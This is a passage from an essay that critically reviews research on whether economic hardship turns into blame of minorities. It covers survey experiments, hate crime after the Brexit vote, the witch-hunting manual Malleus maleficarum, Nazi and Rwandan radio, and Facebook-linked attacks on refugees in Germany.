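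The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of people interviewed, because everyone interviewed in a country in the same quarter has the same uncertainty score. Fifty-six countries and six rounds of the survey give at most a few hundred separate scores. Berggren and colleagues make no strong causal claim, and their estimates shrink when they allow for each country's long-term trend.

The pattern reversed in North America and Asia, where people were less accepting of Muslims in uncertain periods. Berggren and colleagues suggest that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the wars that followed led North Americans to blame Muslims for the uncertainty. If so, the effect of uncertainty depended on whether people already associated the group with the trouble.

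The effect may also depend on age. *Economic or Political Uncertainty in Early Life Reduces Later Tolerance* (2026), by the same researchers, found that people who lived through uncertainty between the ages of 6 and 12, or 18 and 25, were less tolerant as adults. That study covers attitudes to gay men and lesbians in 26 countries (Prague University of Economics and Business, *Those Who Experienced Uncertainty in Youth May Be Less Tolerant in Adulthood*), so the two results are not directly comparable.

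The survey is evidence against the idea that whole populations turn on minorities whenever the future looks uncertain. But a small rise in average acceptance would not necessarily protect anyone, since a mob needs only a few hundred people.

### Rare, but not random

Bad times make people more likely to attack a minority in some settings, but usually no such attack follows. The epidemics that Cohn found passed without scapegoating do not refute this link, because attacks can become more likely and still be rare. In Meatu, for example, witch murders were rare even in the years when they doubled.

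A believable accusation, such as that wells were poisoned or doctors were murdering patients, probably plays some part in making hardship dangerous. But it is easy to find such an accusation after the violence and to overlook the ones that never caught on. In Philadelphia in 1793, many people thought that Black residents were immune to the yellow fever that was killing their neighbours. A rumour that they had caused it would have been easy to start, but Cohn found no sign that anyone blamed them.

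## How does hardship turn into blame today?

Modern surveys and experiments give more direct evidence of how people think than court registers and chronicles do, but they study questionnaire answers and choices about small sums of money rather than massacres.

Imagine a man who loses his job in a recession and then complains in public that immigrants are ruining the country. Losing the job may have changed what he believes. He may have believed it for years, and the recession gave him a respectable reason to say it. Or he may be repeating a politician who needed someone to blame for the recession. All three explanations can be true at once, but each requires different evidence, and most studies test only one.

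### Punishing someone known to be innocent

The older theories of displaced aggression don't require a false belief. *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2023) tested them with a game in which everyone knew who was guilty. The main players were 337 Slovak students in eastern Slovakia, where Roma people are about 15 percent of the population and face widespread discrimination.

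Each student learned about three strangers who had each earned €8 for some work. One, the wrongdoer, could destroy some or all of the earnings of another, the victim, but gained nothing by doing so. The third was a bystander who did nothing. The student could not take money from the wrongdoer but could take it from the bystander, at a cost of 10 cents per euro. The victim was always Slovak. The researchers randomly varied whether the wrongdoer and the bystander were Slovak or Roma, and used photographs to show this to the students.

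When the wrongdoer did no harm, students took almost nothing from the bystander, whether he was Slovak or Roma. For each euro the wrongdoer destroyed, they took another 8 cents from a Slovak bystander and 16 cents from a Roma one, or about €0.64 and €1.28 if the victim lost all €8. Students took more from Roma bystanders even when the wrongdoer was Slovak, so they were not simply punishing Roma people for what another Roma person had done.

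Only 23 percent of the students ever took money from a bystander. In a separate round, they could punish the wrongdoer instead, and they responded to the harm about five times as strongly as when they could only take from a bystander. They never had both options at once, so the game does not show whether punishing the wrongdoer would have protected the bystander.

Bauer and colleagues also ran the game with 484 young Roma adults, who took no more from Slovak bystanders than from Roma ones. This fits the idea that people displace punishment onto weaker groups, but the evidence is shaky because some players may have misunderstood the game. Roma players took nearly €1 from a Roma bystander even when nobody had done any harm, and about a quarter still got a question about the rules wrong on the second attempt.

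In most of the historical cases, attackers could loot, escape a debt or get rid of a competitor. The Slovak students had nothing to gain and paid to harm a bystander, so self-interest cannot explain what they did. A wish to impress others cannot explain it either, because they decided in private. Perhaps anger weakened their self-control, or the wrongdoer's behaviour made their own seem more acceptable. Or they may have resented seeing a Roma bystander end up with more money than a Slovak victim.

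The game differs greatly from a recession. It begins with a deliberate, spiteful act by an identifiable person, and punishing someone cost very little. All the experimenters were Slovak, which may have affected how the Roma players behaved. There was also no scapegoating narrative behind the students' hostility, since nobody claimed that the bystander had caused the harm.

### Does hardship make people believe the story?

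*Personal Economic Shocks and Public Opposition to Unauthorized Immigration* used a survey that followed the same Americans from 2007 to 2020 and found that people became more opposed to unauthorised immigration after economic setbacks, especially job loss. But people can oppose immigration without blaming immigrants for those setbacks.

Hattersley, Skipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Interplay Between Economic Hardship, Anomie, and Conspiracy Beliefs*, measured blame more directly, in six studies of 3,643 people in Britain and Ireland. They proposed that hardship leads to anomie, a sense that society is breaking down. In their account, people then look for an explanation and find one in conspiracy theories about immigrants, which makes them more hostile.

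The three studies of people's real circumstances fit this account. For example, people in poorer English postcodes scored higher than those in richer ones for anomie (4.78 compared with 4.57 out of 7) and for belief in conspiracy theories about non-European immigrants (2.61 compared with 2.34). However, one statement used to measure anomie was "I barely recognise what this country is becoming". People who dislike immigration would probably agree with this because of that dislike, so the measure may partly capture the attitude it is supposed to explain.

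Believing conspiracy theories could also make people feel less financially secure, since someone who thinks that hidden enemies are wrecking the economy has good reason to worry about money. *New study flips the script on conspiracy beliefs and economic insecurity* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in 17 European countries in which people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 felt less secure financially.

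Experiments avoid this problem by assigning hardship at random. Hattersley and colleagues asked people to imagine moving to an island country called Bimboola, where they belonged to either a rich group or a poor one. To make this more vivid, the researchers had participants choose a car, a house and clothes that their group could afford.

Being poor in Bimboola increased anomie, from 3.83 to 4.13 in the British experiment and from 3.92 to 4.36 in the Irish one. It did not clearly increase belief in conspiracy theories. In the British experiment, the poor group scored slightly lower than the rich group (2.28 compared with 2.39), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

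Hattersley and colleagues still report a statistically significant indirect effect, in which poverty predicted anomie and anomie predicted conspiracy belief. But both links are weak. In the British experiment, their standardised estimates are 0.16 and 0.11, where 0 means no relationship, and the indirect effect is the product of the two, about 0.02. The second link is also only a correlation, because the researchers did not manipulate anomie.

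In the last experiment, half of the 788 participants also read a short article claiming that non-European immigrants were secretly working to destabilise Bimboola's economy. Everyone then rated how likely they were to take part in violence against immigrants, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without the article, the poor group scored 0.15 points lower than the rich group, which is not a clear difference. Among those who read it, the poor group scored 0.35 points higher, which makes the interaction effect 0.50 points.

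This resembles the Russian pogroms, where hardship did little alone but much more when combined with another factor. Here that factor was the accusation itself. This experiment is the only one among these studies that varied both hardship and the story, so it deserves some weight, but not too much. The average score was 1.44, so nearly everyone rejected violence. People who weren't given the article read nothing instead, so some who read it may have guessed what answers the researchers expected. The result was weaker for non-violent actions such as boycotts, and absent for views on immigration policy.

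The article raised belief in the conspiracy from 2.30 to 3.42, but average belief was almost the same in the rich and poor groups. If the result on violence is real, poverty may have made people more willing to act on the accusation without making it more convincing. Anomie, which is central to the theory, did not help explain who responded to the article.

### A crisis as an excuse

The excuse that Bursztyn and colleagues describe works by changing what other people conclude about someone who is openly hostile to immigrants.

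Suppose 10 people in a town join an anti-immigration group because they dislike foreigners, and 2 join because they are worried about their jobs. A neighbour who assumes that every member is prejudiced would be right about 10 of the 12. Then a factory closes, and another 20 people join because they are worried about work. Now the neighbour would be right about only 10 of the 32. The first 10 members are as prejudiced as before, but their membership is weaker evidence of it, so other prejudiced people who had stayed away for fear of disapproval may join. Each newcomer with a genuine worry therefore makes it a little easier for prejudiced people to speak up.

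To test part of this, Bursztyn and colleagues told 1,952 Americans about Mike, a factory worker who lost his job in the 2008 financial crisis and had joined an anti-immigration organisation. Half read that he joined shortly before the crisis, and half that he joined shortly after. The researchers then asked why he had joined and counted certain words in the answers.

| Words used to explain why Mike joined | Joined before the crisis | Joined after the crisis |
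|---|---|---|
| Racism, bigotry or similar, all respondents | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Racism, bigotry or similar, Biden voters | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| Racism, bigotry or similar, Trump voters | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Jobs or work, all respondents | 73.8% | 80.2% |

The crisis halved the share of people who attributed Mike's decision to prejudice. Most of the change came from Biden voters, who were much more likely to see prejudice in the first place. This matters because people who dislike immigrants have the most to fear from the disapproval of Biden voters, who became more lenient.

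However, nearly three-quarters of respondents mentioned jobs even when Mike joined before the crisis, when he still had stable, well-paid work. So the economic excuse was already available before the crisis, which only made it somewhat more convincing. The word count is also crude, since it would miss an answer such as "he doesn't like foreigners", which uses none of the words counted as mentions of prejudice.

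The experiment measured how observers judged Mike, not how people like Mike behave. For the mechanism to work outside the survey, prejudiced people must notice that others have become more lenient and then speak or act more openly. The evidence for that step comes from elections rather than economic crises.

### When an election reveals what others think

The UK Independence Party's win in the 2014 European Parliament elections and the 2016 vote to leave the European Union showed stronger anti-immigrant feeling in Britain than many people had expected. In *Information Shocks, Attitudes toward Immigrants, and Hate Crime*, Bradley, Albornoz and colleagues (2026) studied racial and religious hate crimes in nearly all of England and Wales from 2002 to 2019. After the votes, hate crime increased more in areas where people viewed immigrants more favourably. Where attitudes were one standard deviation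 more favourable, the increase was larger by about 20 percent of the average level of hate crime, and the difference lasted for years.

Their explanation is that people judge the country partly by the place where they live. In their model, a person's estimate of national opinion is

estimate = w × local opinion + (1 − w) × public information,

where w is smaller when the public information is more reliable. Suppose opinion runs from 0 (hostile to immigrants) to 10 (friendly), and the public information before the vote is vague and suggests 6, so w is one half. In a friendly town with a local opinion of 8, people estimate the country at 7. In a hostile town with a local opinion of 2, they estimate it at 4.

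A referendum then gives much better information, which suggests 3, and w falls to a quarter. The estimate drops from 7 to 4.25 in the friendly town and from 4 to 2.75 in the hostile town. Both towns learn that the country is less friendly than they thought, but the friendly town is more surprised. Its xenophobic minority discovers that millions of people share their views, and some of the minority start to act on those views. The hostile town's xenophobes had mostly assumed already that millions agreed with them.

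Bradley and colleagues found some direct support for this. In a survey of almost 1,500 people, those with anti-immigrant views were more willing to voice them after the votes if they lived in immigrant-friendly areas. Murder and burglary did not follow the same pattern as hate crime. The rise in hate crime also lasted too long to have come from groups of outsiders travelling to immigrant-friendly areas.

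The main weakness is that the data cover only crimes known to the police. People in immigrant-friendly areas may have become more likely to report abuse after the referendum, or to describe it as racist. Bradley and colleagues found no change in how often victims reported similar types of crime and allowed for differences between police forces, but they accept that they cannot fully rule out a change in reporting. If friendly areas already had more hate crime, an equal percentage rise everywhere would also produce a larger increase in the number of crimes there.

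An earlier analysis reached the opposite conclusion. Economics Observatory reports that racial and religious hate crime jumped more after the referendum in areas that voted to leave, and suggests that more people there may have shared the sentiment that the vote revealed. One analysis classifies areas by attitudes to immigrants and the other by votes, but that difference does not easily explain the conflicting results, because strongly pro-Leave areas tended to be less favourable to immigration. Hate crime clearly rose after the referendum, but it is much less certain where it rose most.

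Neither vote was an economic shock, and the hate crimes rose before leaving the European Union had caused any apparent economic damage. So an event can make prejudice easier to express even if nobody becomes poorer. This may help explain why political turmoil mattered so much in the Russian Empire. After October 1905, people who hated Jews could see attacks in other towns and conclude that many others felt the same way, though there are no surveys from the time to confirm that they reasoned like this.

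### Losing ground to the neighbours

The Slovak students may have been influenced by resentment at seeing a Roma person end up with more than a Slovak, and similar resentment could operate across a whole labour market. In *Relative Exposure to Negative Economic Shocks, Racial Animus, and Voting*, Jones, Owen and Sung (2026) examined what happened in the United States when imports from China grew rapidly after 2000. They argue that a dominant group becomes more hostile when it loses more than another group nearby, because its members feel their position is threatened.

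An earlier draft (Jones, Owen and Sung, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary counties where textile imports rise by 40 percent. A group's exposure is the share of its members who work in textiles, multiplied by 0.4.

| | White workers in textiles | Black workers in textiles | White exposure | Black exposure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 60% | 10% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| County B | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

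White workers suffer equally in both counties, and County B suffers more overall. Yet Jones and colleagues expect white hostility towards Black people to grow in County A but not in County B. A simple theory that frustration leads to aggression would not predict this, because white workers have the same reason to be frustrated in both.

They tested the idea on American commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labour market, between 2000 and 2020. For each zone, they combined the growth of Chinese imports in each industry with the shares of white and Black workers employed in that industry in 2000. Because the shares date from 2000, later changes in racial attitudes could not have affected them.

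Where white workers were more exposed to imports than Black workers, anti-Black animus increased. Jones and colleagues measured this with tests of implicit bias, ratings of how warmly people felt towards Black Americans, and counts of anti-Black hate crimes. The Republican share of the presidential vote also rose. These results held among places with the same overall exposure to imports, so the gap between the groups mattered as well as the size of the loss.

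Places with a large gap may have differed in other ways that became important after 2000, such as how local politicians talked about race. Jones and colleagues allowed zones to follow different trends depending on their education, inequality, share of manufacturing jobs and support for the segregationist George Wallace in 1968. The results remained, which makes other explanations less likely but cannot rule out all of them.

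It is less clear that any of this was blame. Chinese competition closed the factories, and a white worker could have become colder towards his Black neighbours without thinking they were responsible. Jones and colleagues cite a study by Ferrara that found a different pattern for imports overall. In places with more Chinese competition, feelings towards Hispanic and Asian Americans became more negative, while feelings towards Black Americans did not change. The hostility to Asian Americans looks more like misdirected blame, since a person could easily connect them with China. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who they think caused the job losses.

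### What politicians gain from blame

Politicians can make either of the other routes more effective. They can spread an accusation to people who had not thought of it, and when a prominent person repeats it, supporters have less to fear from doing the same. A politician who cannot reopen a factory may also find it easier to blame someone for its closure.

In *The Minority Card*, a 2026 conference paper, Hunter and Shin argue that American politicians blame immigrants to attract minority voters as well as white ones, especially conservative minority voters in places where the economy is struggling. Most research assumes that politicians do this to win over the white majority. Hunter and Shin expect appeals to minority voters to be most common where economic shocks have weakened voters' loyalty to a party, and where politicians gain more from symbolic gestures than from delivering policies.

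Researchers have collected more than three million tweets by members of Congress from 2013 to 2020, and use language models and other software to identify the ones that blame immigrants, foreign governments or international institutions. They then compare these tweets with local losses of manufacturing jobs, broken down by race. The design is promising because it measures what politicians said, which the studies of lynching could not do. But the conference abstract sets out only the argument and the method, so for now the argument is still a hypothesis. The categories also include accusations that may be partly correct. A member of Congress who blames Chinese trade policy for a factory closure may be exaggerating, but Chinese imports did lead to job losses in the United States.

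There is far more evidence on how voters respond to economic trouble. A meta-analysis combined the results of 36 studies that tried to measure how much economic insecurity causes support for populism, meaning politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Every study found some effect, and several estimated that economic insecurity explains about a third of the recent rise in populism. Of the studies' 144 estimates, 96 showed a clear increase in support, 41 showed no clear effect and 7 showed a decrease.

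The true effect is probably smaller than this suggests, because researchers are more likely to publish striking results. *Does economic hardship really explain populism?*, a commentary on the meta-analysis, reports that correcting for this bias reduced the average correlation from 0.058 to 0.016. These correlations help compare studies but do not translate directly into votes. The commentary also notes that cuts in public spending consistently increased support for populists, while only 28 of the 47 estimates for import competition were clearly positive. People's own sense of hardship was also a more reliable predictor, but it can be a poor guide to how the economy is doing.

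How people voted also depended on what politicians offered. In Italy, people hurt by foreign competition had been turning to the radical right, but many switched to the Five Star Movement once it existed. In the United States, discontent over trade helped the Democrats before 2012 and the Republicans afterwards. The same kind of loss could therefore help parties that told different stories about who was to blame.

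This is one reason votes are a poor measure of scapegoating. The meta-analysis includes left-wing populists, who tend to blame bankers or the rich, as well as right-wing ones who blame immigrants. Some voters will also have supported a party for its promises on pensions and ignored what it said about minorities. And people who vote out a government for cutting their benefits are using elections as intended, to hold the people who made the decision accountable.

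Votes also don't show the difference between believing an accusation and being willing to express it. Ballots are secret, so people don't need an excuse to vote on hostility they would hide in public. A crisis could therefore make people much more openly hostile without changing any votes. To find scapegoating in election data, researchers would need to know whom voters blamed, what for, and whether those people had done it.

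## Did print, radio and social media spread scapegoating, and more so in hard times?

Most of the historical studies of persecution have no measure of who heard the accusation. For the pogroms of 1905, Castañeda Dower and colleagues had to use distance from a railway as a rough guide to where antisemitic propaganda had arrived. Books, broadcasts and websites are easier to trace. Researchers can find out when a printer published a book or which villages a radio signal reached, and compare people who could have received the message with those who could not.

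Such comparisons can show whether spreading a scapegoating narrative led to more persecution. To show that it did more damage in hard times, researchers must also compare people who were suffering with people who were not, and very few have.

### The witch-hunter's manual

In 1484 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, went to Ravensburg in southern Germany to help investigate a group of women accused of causing strange weather and an outbreak of plague. The authorities executed two of them. Three years later Kramer published the *Malleus maleficarum*, partly to rebuke churchmen who had obstructed his other investigations.

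Villagers had feared witches for centuries, but Kramer described them as members of a satanic conspiracy against Christian society. He told town judges how to catch and convict witches, and recommended torture and hearsay evidence that courts did not normally allow. To make the book look respectable, he included the approval of Cologne's theologians and a papal bull against witchcraft.

In his 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari points out that the printing press, often credited with the scientific revolution, also spread the *Malleus*, which sold far better than Copernicus's book on the motion of the planets. He concludes that making information easier to spread does not by itself help the truth win, and he applies this lesson to social media and AI. The Conversation's *From printing presses to Facebook feeds* goes further, claiming that the witch hunts "could not have had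 the reach they did" without printed manuals.

The most direct test of this claim is a 2024 study of how witch-hunting spread. Three sociologists followed 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 to 1650 and recorded when each held its first known witch trial. Only about a quarter held one. Printers in nine cities published a total of 28 editions of the *Malleus*.

The odds of a first trial were about 30 percent higher when the number of editions from the previous ten years was one standard deviation higher (about 2.8 instead of 1.1). First trials were rare, at roughly ten a year for every 10,000 cities, so a 30 percent increase means about three more.

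This modest figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year and so cannot explain why one city tried witches and another did not. The figure shows only that first trials were more common in periods when printers were producing the book. There were only two such periods, one ending in 1520 and the other running from 1574 to 1620. The later one coincided with the worst decades of the witch hunts, when much else was changing.

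Printers may also have reissued the book because trials created demand for it. The sociologists doubt this, because only five of the nine printing cities held trials. But printers sold books far beyond their own cities, so local trials are a poor measure of demand.

Distance allows a fairer test, because it differs from city to city. The sociologists gave each city a score for its exposure to the *Malleus*:

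exposure = the sum, over all recent editions, of 1/√d,

where d is the distance to the city that printed the edition. An edition from 25 kilometres away therefore counts twice as much as one from 100 kilometres away. If reading the book set off trials, cities with high scores should have started sooner, but they did not. The sociologists reply that books travel well, and more than 800 copies of this one survive. That is a reasonable explanation, but it leaves the study without any comparison between cities that had the book and cities that did not.

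The influence of neighbouring cities mattered more. A city was more likely to hold its first trial if courts nearby had recently tried many people. Cities with more direct trading links were also more likely to start, and the odds were roughly twelve times as high in cities whose trading partners were well connected. An estimate that large calls for some caution because well-connected cities also tended to be big, and the main analysis does not account separately for population.

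The sociologists explain these results with a model of slow adoption. Some new habits spread through a single contact, but trying witches was expensive and risky, and nobody could be sure it would do any good. A town council could find the *Malleus* convincing and still do nothing until a similar town had gone first. Each town that acted then became an example to its own neighbours.

Some cases fit this model. A chaplain who had worked with Kramer in Ravensburg moved to nearby Isny and promoted a hunt that killed dozens of people. Nuremberg's council was consulting the *Malleus* by 1489, but the great waves of trials came much later, when specialists known as witch commissioners offered rulers their services. The sociologists also found no immediate link between new editions and trials. Councils taking years to decide would explain this, but so would the book having no influence. Neighbouring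 cities also shared rulers, wars and bad harvests, so their trials could have clustered even if no city copied another.

Unusual temperature and rainfall made no difference to when a city held its first trial. This finding adds little to the earlier evidence on weather, because the weather figures come from a climate model's simulation of past centuries, which is a poor guide to any particular year. The data also leave out villages, where people depended most directly on the harvest.

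Harari is right that the press spread a false and dangerous theory, and Kramer's endorsements helped make it respectable. But little statistical evidence supports the stronger claim that printed manuals caused the witch hunts. Printers also sold books by sceptics. The physician Johann Weyer argued in print in 1563 that supposed witches were ill and needed treatment. Montaigne complained in a book of his own that the witches of his neighbourhood were "in mortal danger every time some new author comes along".

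### Nazi radio and its listeners

Radio is a better test than print, because hills and distance determine who can receive a signal, and these have little to do with what people already believe. In Germany the message also changed while most of the transmitters stayed where they were. Until 1929 German radio mostly avoided politics. The government then introduced political news in its own favour and kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations.

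Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, calculated radio signal strength in each district and city. They estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 percent. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, the party won 43.9 percent, compared with an estimated 41 percent or so without radio. Signal strength did not predict how districts had voted before radio became political, which makes it less likely that existing differences between districts explain these results.

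People voted for the Nazis for many reasons, so these figures are weak evidence of scapegoating. Adena and colleagues therefore looked at two more direct signs of hostility to Jews. One was the number of letters residents wrote to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938. The other was the number of Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 22 percent more letters and 21 percent more deportations. The average city had only 1.76 letters and 11.7 deportations, so the increases come to about 0.4 of a letter and two or three deportations per city.

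The effect of radio varied widely around these averages. In cities that had attacked their Jews during the Black Death, it was between 2.6 and 3.8 times as large as in the average city. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a stronger signal was associated with 45 percent *fewer* letters and 28 percent fewer deportations. Adena and colleagues think that listeners there recognised the claims about Jews as false and came to trust the regime less, and that some may have hidden Jews.

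A broadcast can change what people believe about Jews, or it can signal that people won't be punished for acting on what they already believe. Such a signal might do nothing in a tolerant city, but it should not make people there less hostile. If this backfire is real, it therefore suggests that the broadcasts changed beliefs. Adena and colleagues conclude that at least some of the effect came from beliefs becoming more or less hostile.

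The backfire is less certain than the other results because it relies on a pogrom in 1349 as a measure of antisemitism in the 1930s. This measure comes from Voigtländer and Voth's work and has the same weakness here, since neighbouring towns may resemble each other for other reasons. The finding that radio did more harm in antisemitic places is stronger, because it also holds when antisemitism is measured by the vote for an antisemitic party in 1924. Where that vote was one standard deviation above average, radio's effect on both letters and deportations was about twice as large.

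Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, cites two other studies with similar patterns. In the United States, Chan and colleagues found that broadband internet increased racial hate crimes only in areas that already had more racism. In Indonesia, Weeraratne found that anti-Chinese riots followed campaigns organised by elites against minorities only where local conditions made the accusations seem relevant.

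This looks like the opposite of what Bradley and colleagues found in Britain, where hate crime rose most in areas friendly to immigrants. The results may differ because the referendum revealed how many people shared a prejudice, whereas a broadcast repeats an accusation and most easily convinces people who already half believe it.

### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

In Rwanda, extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority between April and July 1994. The country was already at war with a Tutsi-led rebel army, and the killing began after someone shot down the president's plane. RTLM, a popular radio station founded by Hutu hardliners in 1993 and nicknamed "radio machete", blamed the war on Tutsis in general, not only the rebels. Its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches, accused them of plotting to take power, and told listeners to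 kill them in self-defence.

In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much violence the station caused. Two neighbouring villages could be at the same altitude and the same distance from a transmitter, but have different reception because a hill blocked the signal to one of them. He compared 1,065 villages with others in the same district, and counted how many people local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide.

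Where RTLM coverage was one standard deviation greater, about 12 to 13 percent more people took part in the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or roughly 10 percent of the total, to RTLM. Coverage by another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect.

Much of RTLM's influence was on people who could not hear it. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the station added about 6,000 militia members in villages that could receive the broadcasts and another 16,000 in nearby villages, where people who had heard the station and joined in recruited others. Witch trials spread in a similar way, with the message reaching a few people directly and their example reaching many more. Yanagizawa-Drott found no sign that violence by people outside the militias spread between villages.

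The political scientist Scott Straus had challenged the popular view of the station in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, before Yanagizawa-Drott's article appeared. Straus points out that most of the killing took place in April and early May, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. He also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in Rwandan prisons. Of the 176 who answered a question about radio, 85 percent said it had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that a local official or a group of violent men had recruited them in person.

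Each piece of this evidence has weaknesses. Only four of the 34 broadcast transcripts Straus examined definitely come from the weeks when most of the killing happened. Prisoners also have a reason to say that someone in authority made them take part. A man recruited by a neighbour who had listened to RTLM would truthfully answer that radio had not influenced him.

The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. If RTLM was responsible for 10 percent of the perpetrators, the other 90 percent would have taken part without it. Straus concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" effect, mainly by encouraging hardliners and showing people who was in charge. He repeats this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019). Both accounts contradict the idea that the station turned a whole population into killers.

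Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, attacks the 10 percent figure more directly. He argues that reception in a village is a poor guide to who listened. Rwandans heard the radio in bars, at markets and at work, and one militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that information about reception did not help predict violence in villages he had left out of the calculation.

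The objection about listening is correct, but if people in villages with poor reception often heard the broadcasts anyway, exposure varied less between villages than the map suggests, and comparing them would usually understate RTLM's effect. The result on prediction is also less damaging than it sounds, because violence varied enormously between villages for other reasons. A factor that changes it by about 12 percent could be a cause and still be almost useless for predicting it. Danning's concern about where people lived is better founded. If families chose between hillsides and valleys for reasons connected with the violence, the comparison could be biased in either direction.

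It is harder to say how much of the effect came from blame. The presenters correctly made clear that the government wanted Tutsis dead and would not punish anyone for killing them or taking their property. They also threatened Hutus who refused to take part, and the militias carried out such threats. A listener who joined an attack may have blamed Tutsis for the war, but he may also have wanted his neighbour's cattle or feared for his own life.

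The study also does not show that the conditions of 1994 made the broadcasts more effective, because the whole country was in turmoil at once and there were no calm villages to compare with the others. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* argued of an early version of the research that an average effect cannot disprove Straus's view that radio's influence depended on its context.

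### Facebook and attacks on refugees

In *Fanning the flames of hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) found a similar connection between social media and attacks on refugees in Germany. An early draft covered 3,335 attacks over two years, according to the New York Times' *Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany, New Research Suggests*.

Müller and Schwarz (2019) compared attacks in otherwise similar towns with high and low Facebook use. Their draft, *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, reports that the gap between these towns widened when there was more anti-refugee feeling on Facebook. They looked at changes in the gap because towns with more Facebook users might also have differed in many other ways. Posts on other subjects did not have this effect, and the link was weaker when other big news stories distracted people.

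However, Facebook posts might only reflect anger that people were also expressing in pubs and at demonstrations. If so, attacks would rise together with the posts even if nobody had read them. Müller and Schwarz tested this using major Facebook and internet outages, which cut people off from the posts without reducing their anger about refugees. If the posts were causing the extra attacks in towns with high Facebook use, those extra attacks should stop during outages.

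In the 2019 draft, Müller and Schwarz report that outages "fully undo" the link between social media and hate crime. This is good evidence that the posts themselves contributed, though "fully" is probably too strong. There were about 32 attacks a week in all of Germany, so a brief local outage would overlap with few or none, and the result depends on pooling many outages. An outage also stops people from arranging to meet, so attacks may have fallen because would-be attackers could not coordinate, rather than because they saw fewer posts.

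A later study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022), also supports a causal link. It found that after a German law required platforms to remove illegal posts, hate crimes fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users.

These studies are about hostility to refugees in general, much of which may not have been scapegoating. The German economy was doing well at the time, so the attacks are evidence that online hostility can lead to violence without a recession.

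### Did propaganda work better in hard times?

People who have lost their jobs or savings seem likely to be easier to persuade that someone is to blame. Adena and colleagues tried to test this. They expected people in places with very unequal landholdings to be more anxious during the Great Depression, and therefore more open to Nazi propaganda. Where land inequality was one standard deviation above average, radio's effect on letters and deportations was about twice as large as where inequality was average.

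This is weak evidence about hard times. The measure of inequality dates from 1895, and places with large estates differed from other places in their politics, religion and dependence on farming. The letters also date from 1935 to 1938, when Germany had largely recovered from the Depression. The result may show that Nazi propaganda was more effective in unequal places, but not that the slump was the reason.

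The best evidence on hard times comes from the collapse of Danatbank, one of Germany's largest banks, which set off a national banking crisis in July 1931. Nazi propaganda blamed the disaster on the bank's Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt. Doerr, Gissler, Peydró and Voth (2022) found that support for the Nazis grew more in cities whose firms were more closely connected to the bank, and that the increase was larger in cities with a history of antisemitism. After the Nazis took power, attacks on Jews and deportations were also more frequent in the places the crisis had hit.

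An earlier version of their paper compares Danatbank with Dresdner Bank, which failed in the same crisis. Both failures seriously damaged local economies, but only connections to Danatbank strongly predicted votes for the Nazis. If hardship alone had driven people to the Nazis, the two failures should have had similar effects. The difference suggests that people reacted to the story about who had caused the hardship. It also fits Glick's theory, since a banker is a believable culprit for a bank failure.

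Some criticism of Goldschmidt was fair, because he was in charge of Danatbank, which had lent heavily to Nordwolle, a textile company that went bankrupt. Blaming Jews as a group for the bank's collapse was scapegoating. Most had nothing to do with the bank, and some presumably lost money in it.

But Doerr and his colleagues did not measure who had heard the accusation. Nazi newspapers and speakers could reach people in any city, including those with no connection to Danatbank. The study instead compared cities by how much they suffered and how antisemitic they already were. Danatbank's customers may also have differed from Dresdner Bank's in ways that mattered for politics. So the results show that a shock was more dangerous when it came with a believable accusation and an existing prejudice. That is close to showing that propaganda works better in hard times, but a direct test would also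 need to measure people's exposure to the propaganda.

| Evidence | Did exposure to the message vary? | Did hardship vary? | Did researchers test the two together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witch-hunting manual, 553 cities | Yes, mostly over time | Yes, but poorly measured | No |
| Adena and colleagues, German radio | Yes | No, only land inequality | Only indirectly |
| Yanagizawa-Drott, Rwandan radio | Yes | No, the whole country was in crisis | No |
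| Müller and Schwarz, Facebook | Yes | No | No |
| Doerr and colleagues, bank failures | Only through which bank failed | Yes | Partly |

Hattersley and colleagues varied both hardship and the accusation in their Bimboola experiment, but none of these studies of real events measured both for the same people and estimated their interaction. One practical reason is that a researcher needs a shock that hit some places but not others, a message that reached some places but not others, and enough overlap between the two to compare all four combinations.

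A recession could also make it harder for some people to hear a scapegoating narrative, even as it makes people more receptive to one. In early 1933 the Nazis aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Adena and colleagues estimate that the broadcasts persuaded only about 10 percent of listeners who would not otherwise have voted for the Nazis, partly, they think, because the people most likely to switch were not listening.

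The German election of 1930 shows that messages other than accusations can also work in bad times. The Depression had begun, unemployment was rising fast, and the Nazis had a ready explanation for it. Yet where radio reception was good, the government's broadcasts reduced the Nazi vote by more than the Nazis' own broadcasts raised it in 1933. The two campaigns are hard to compare, because the government's lasted longer and it is easier to put people off a party than to win them over to it. Even so, many Germans in the slump were willing to listen to the other side.

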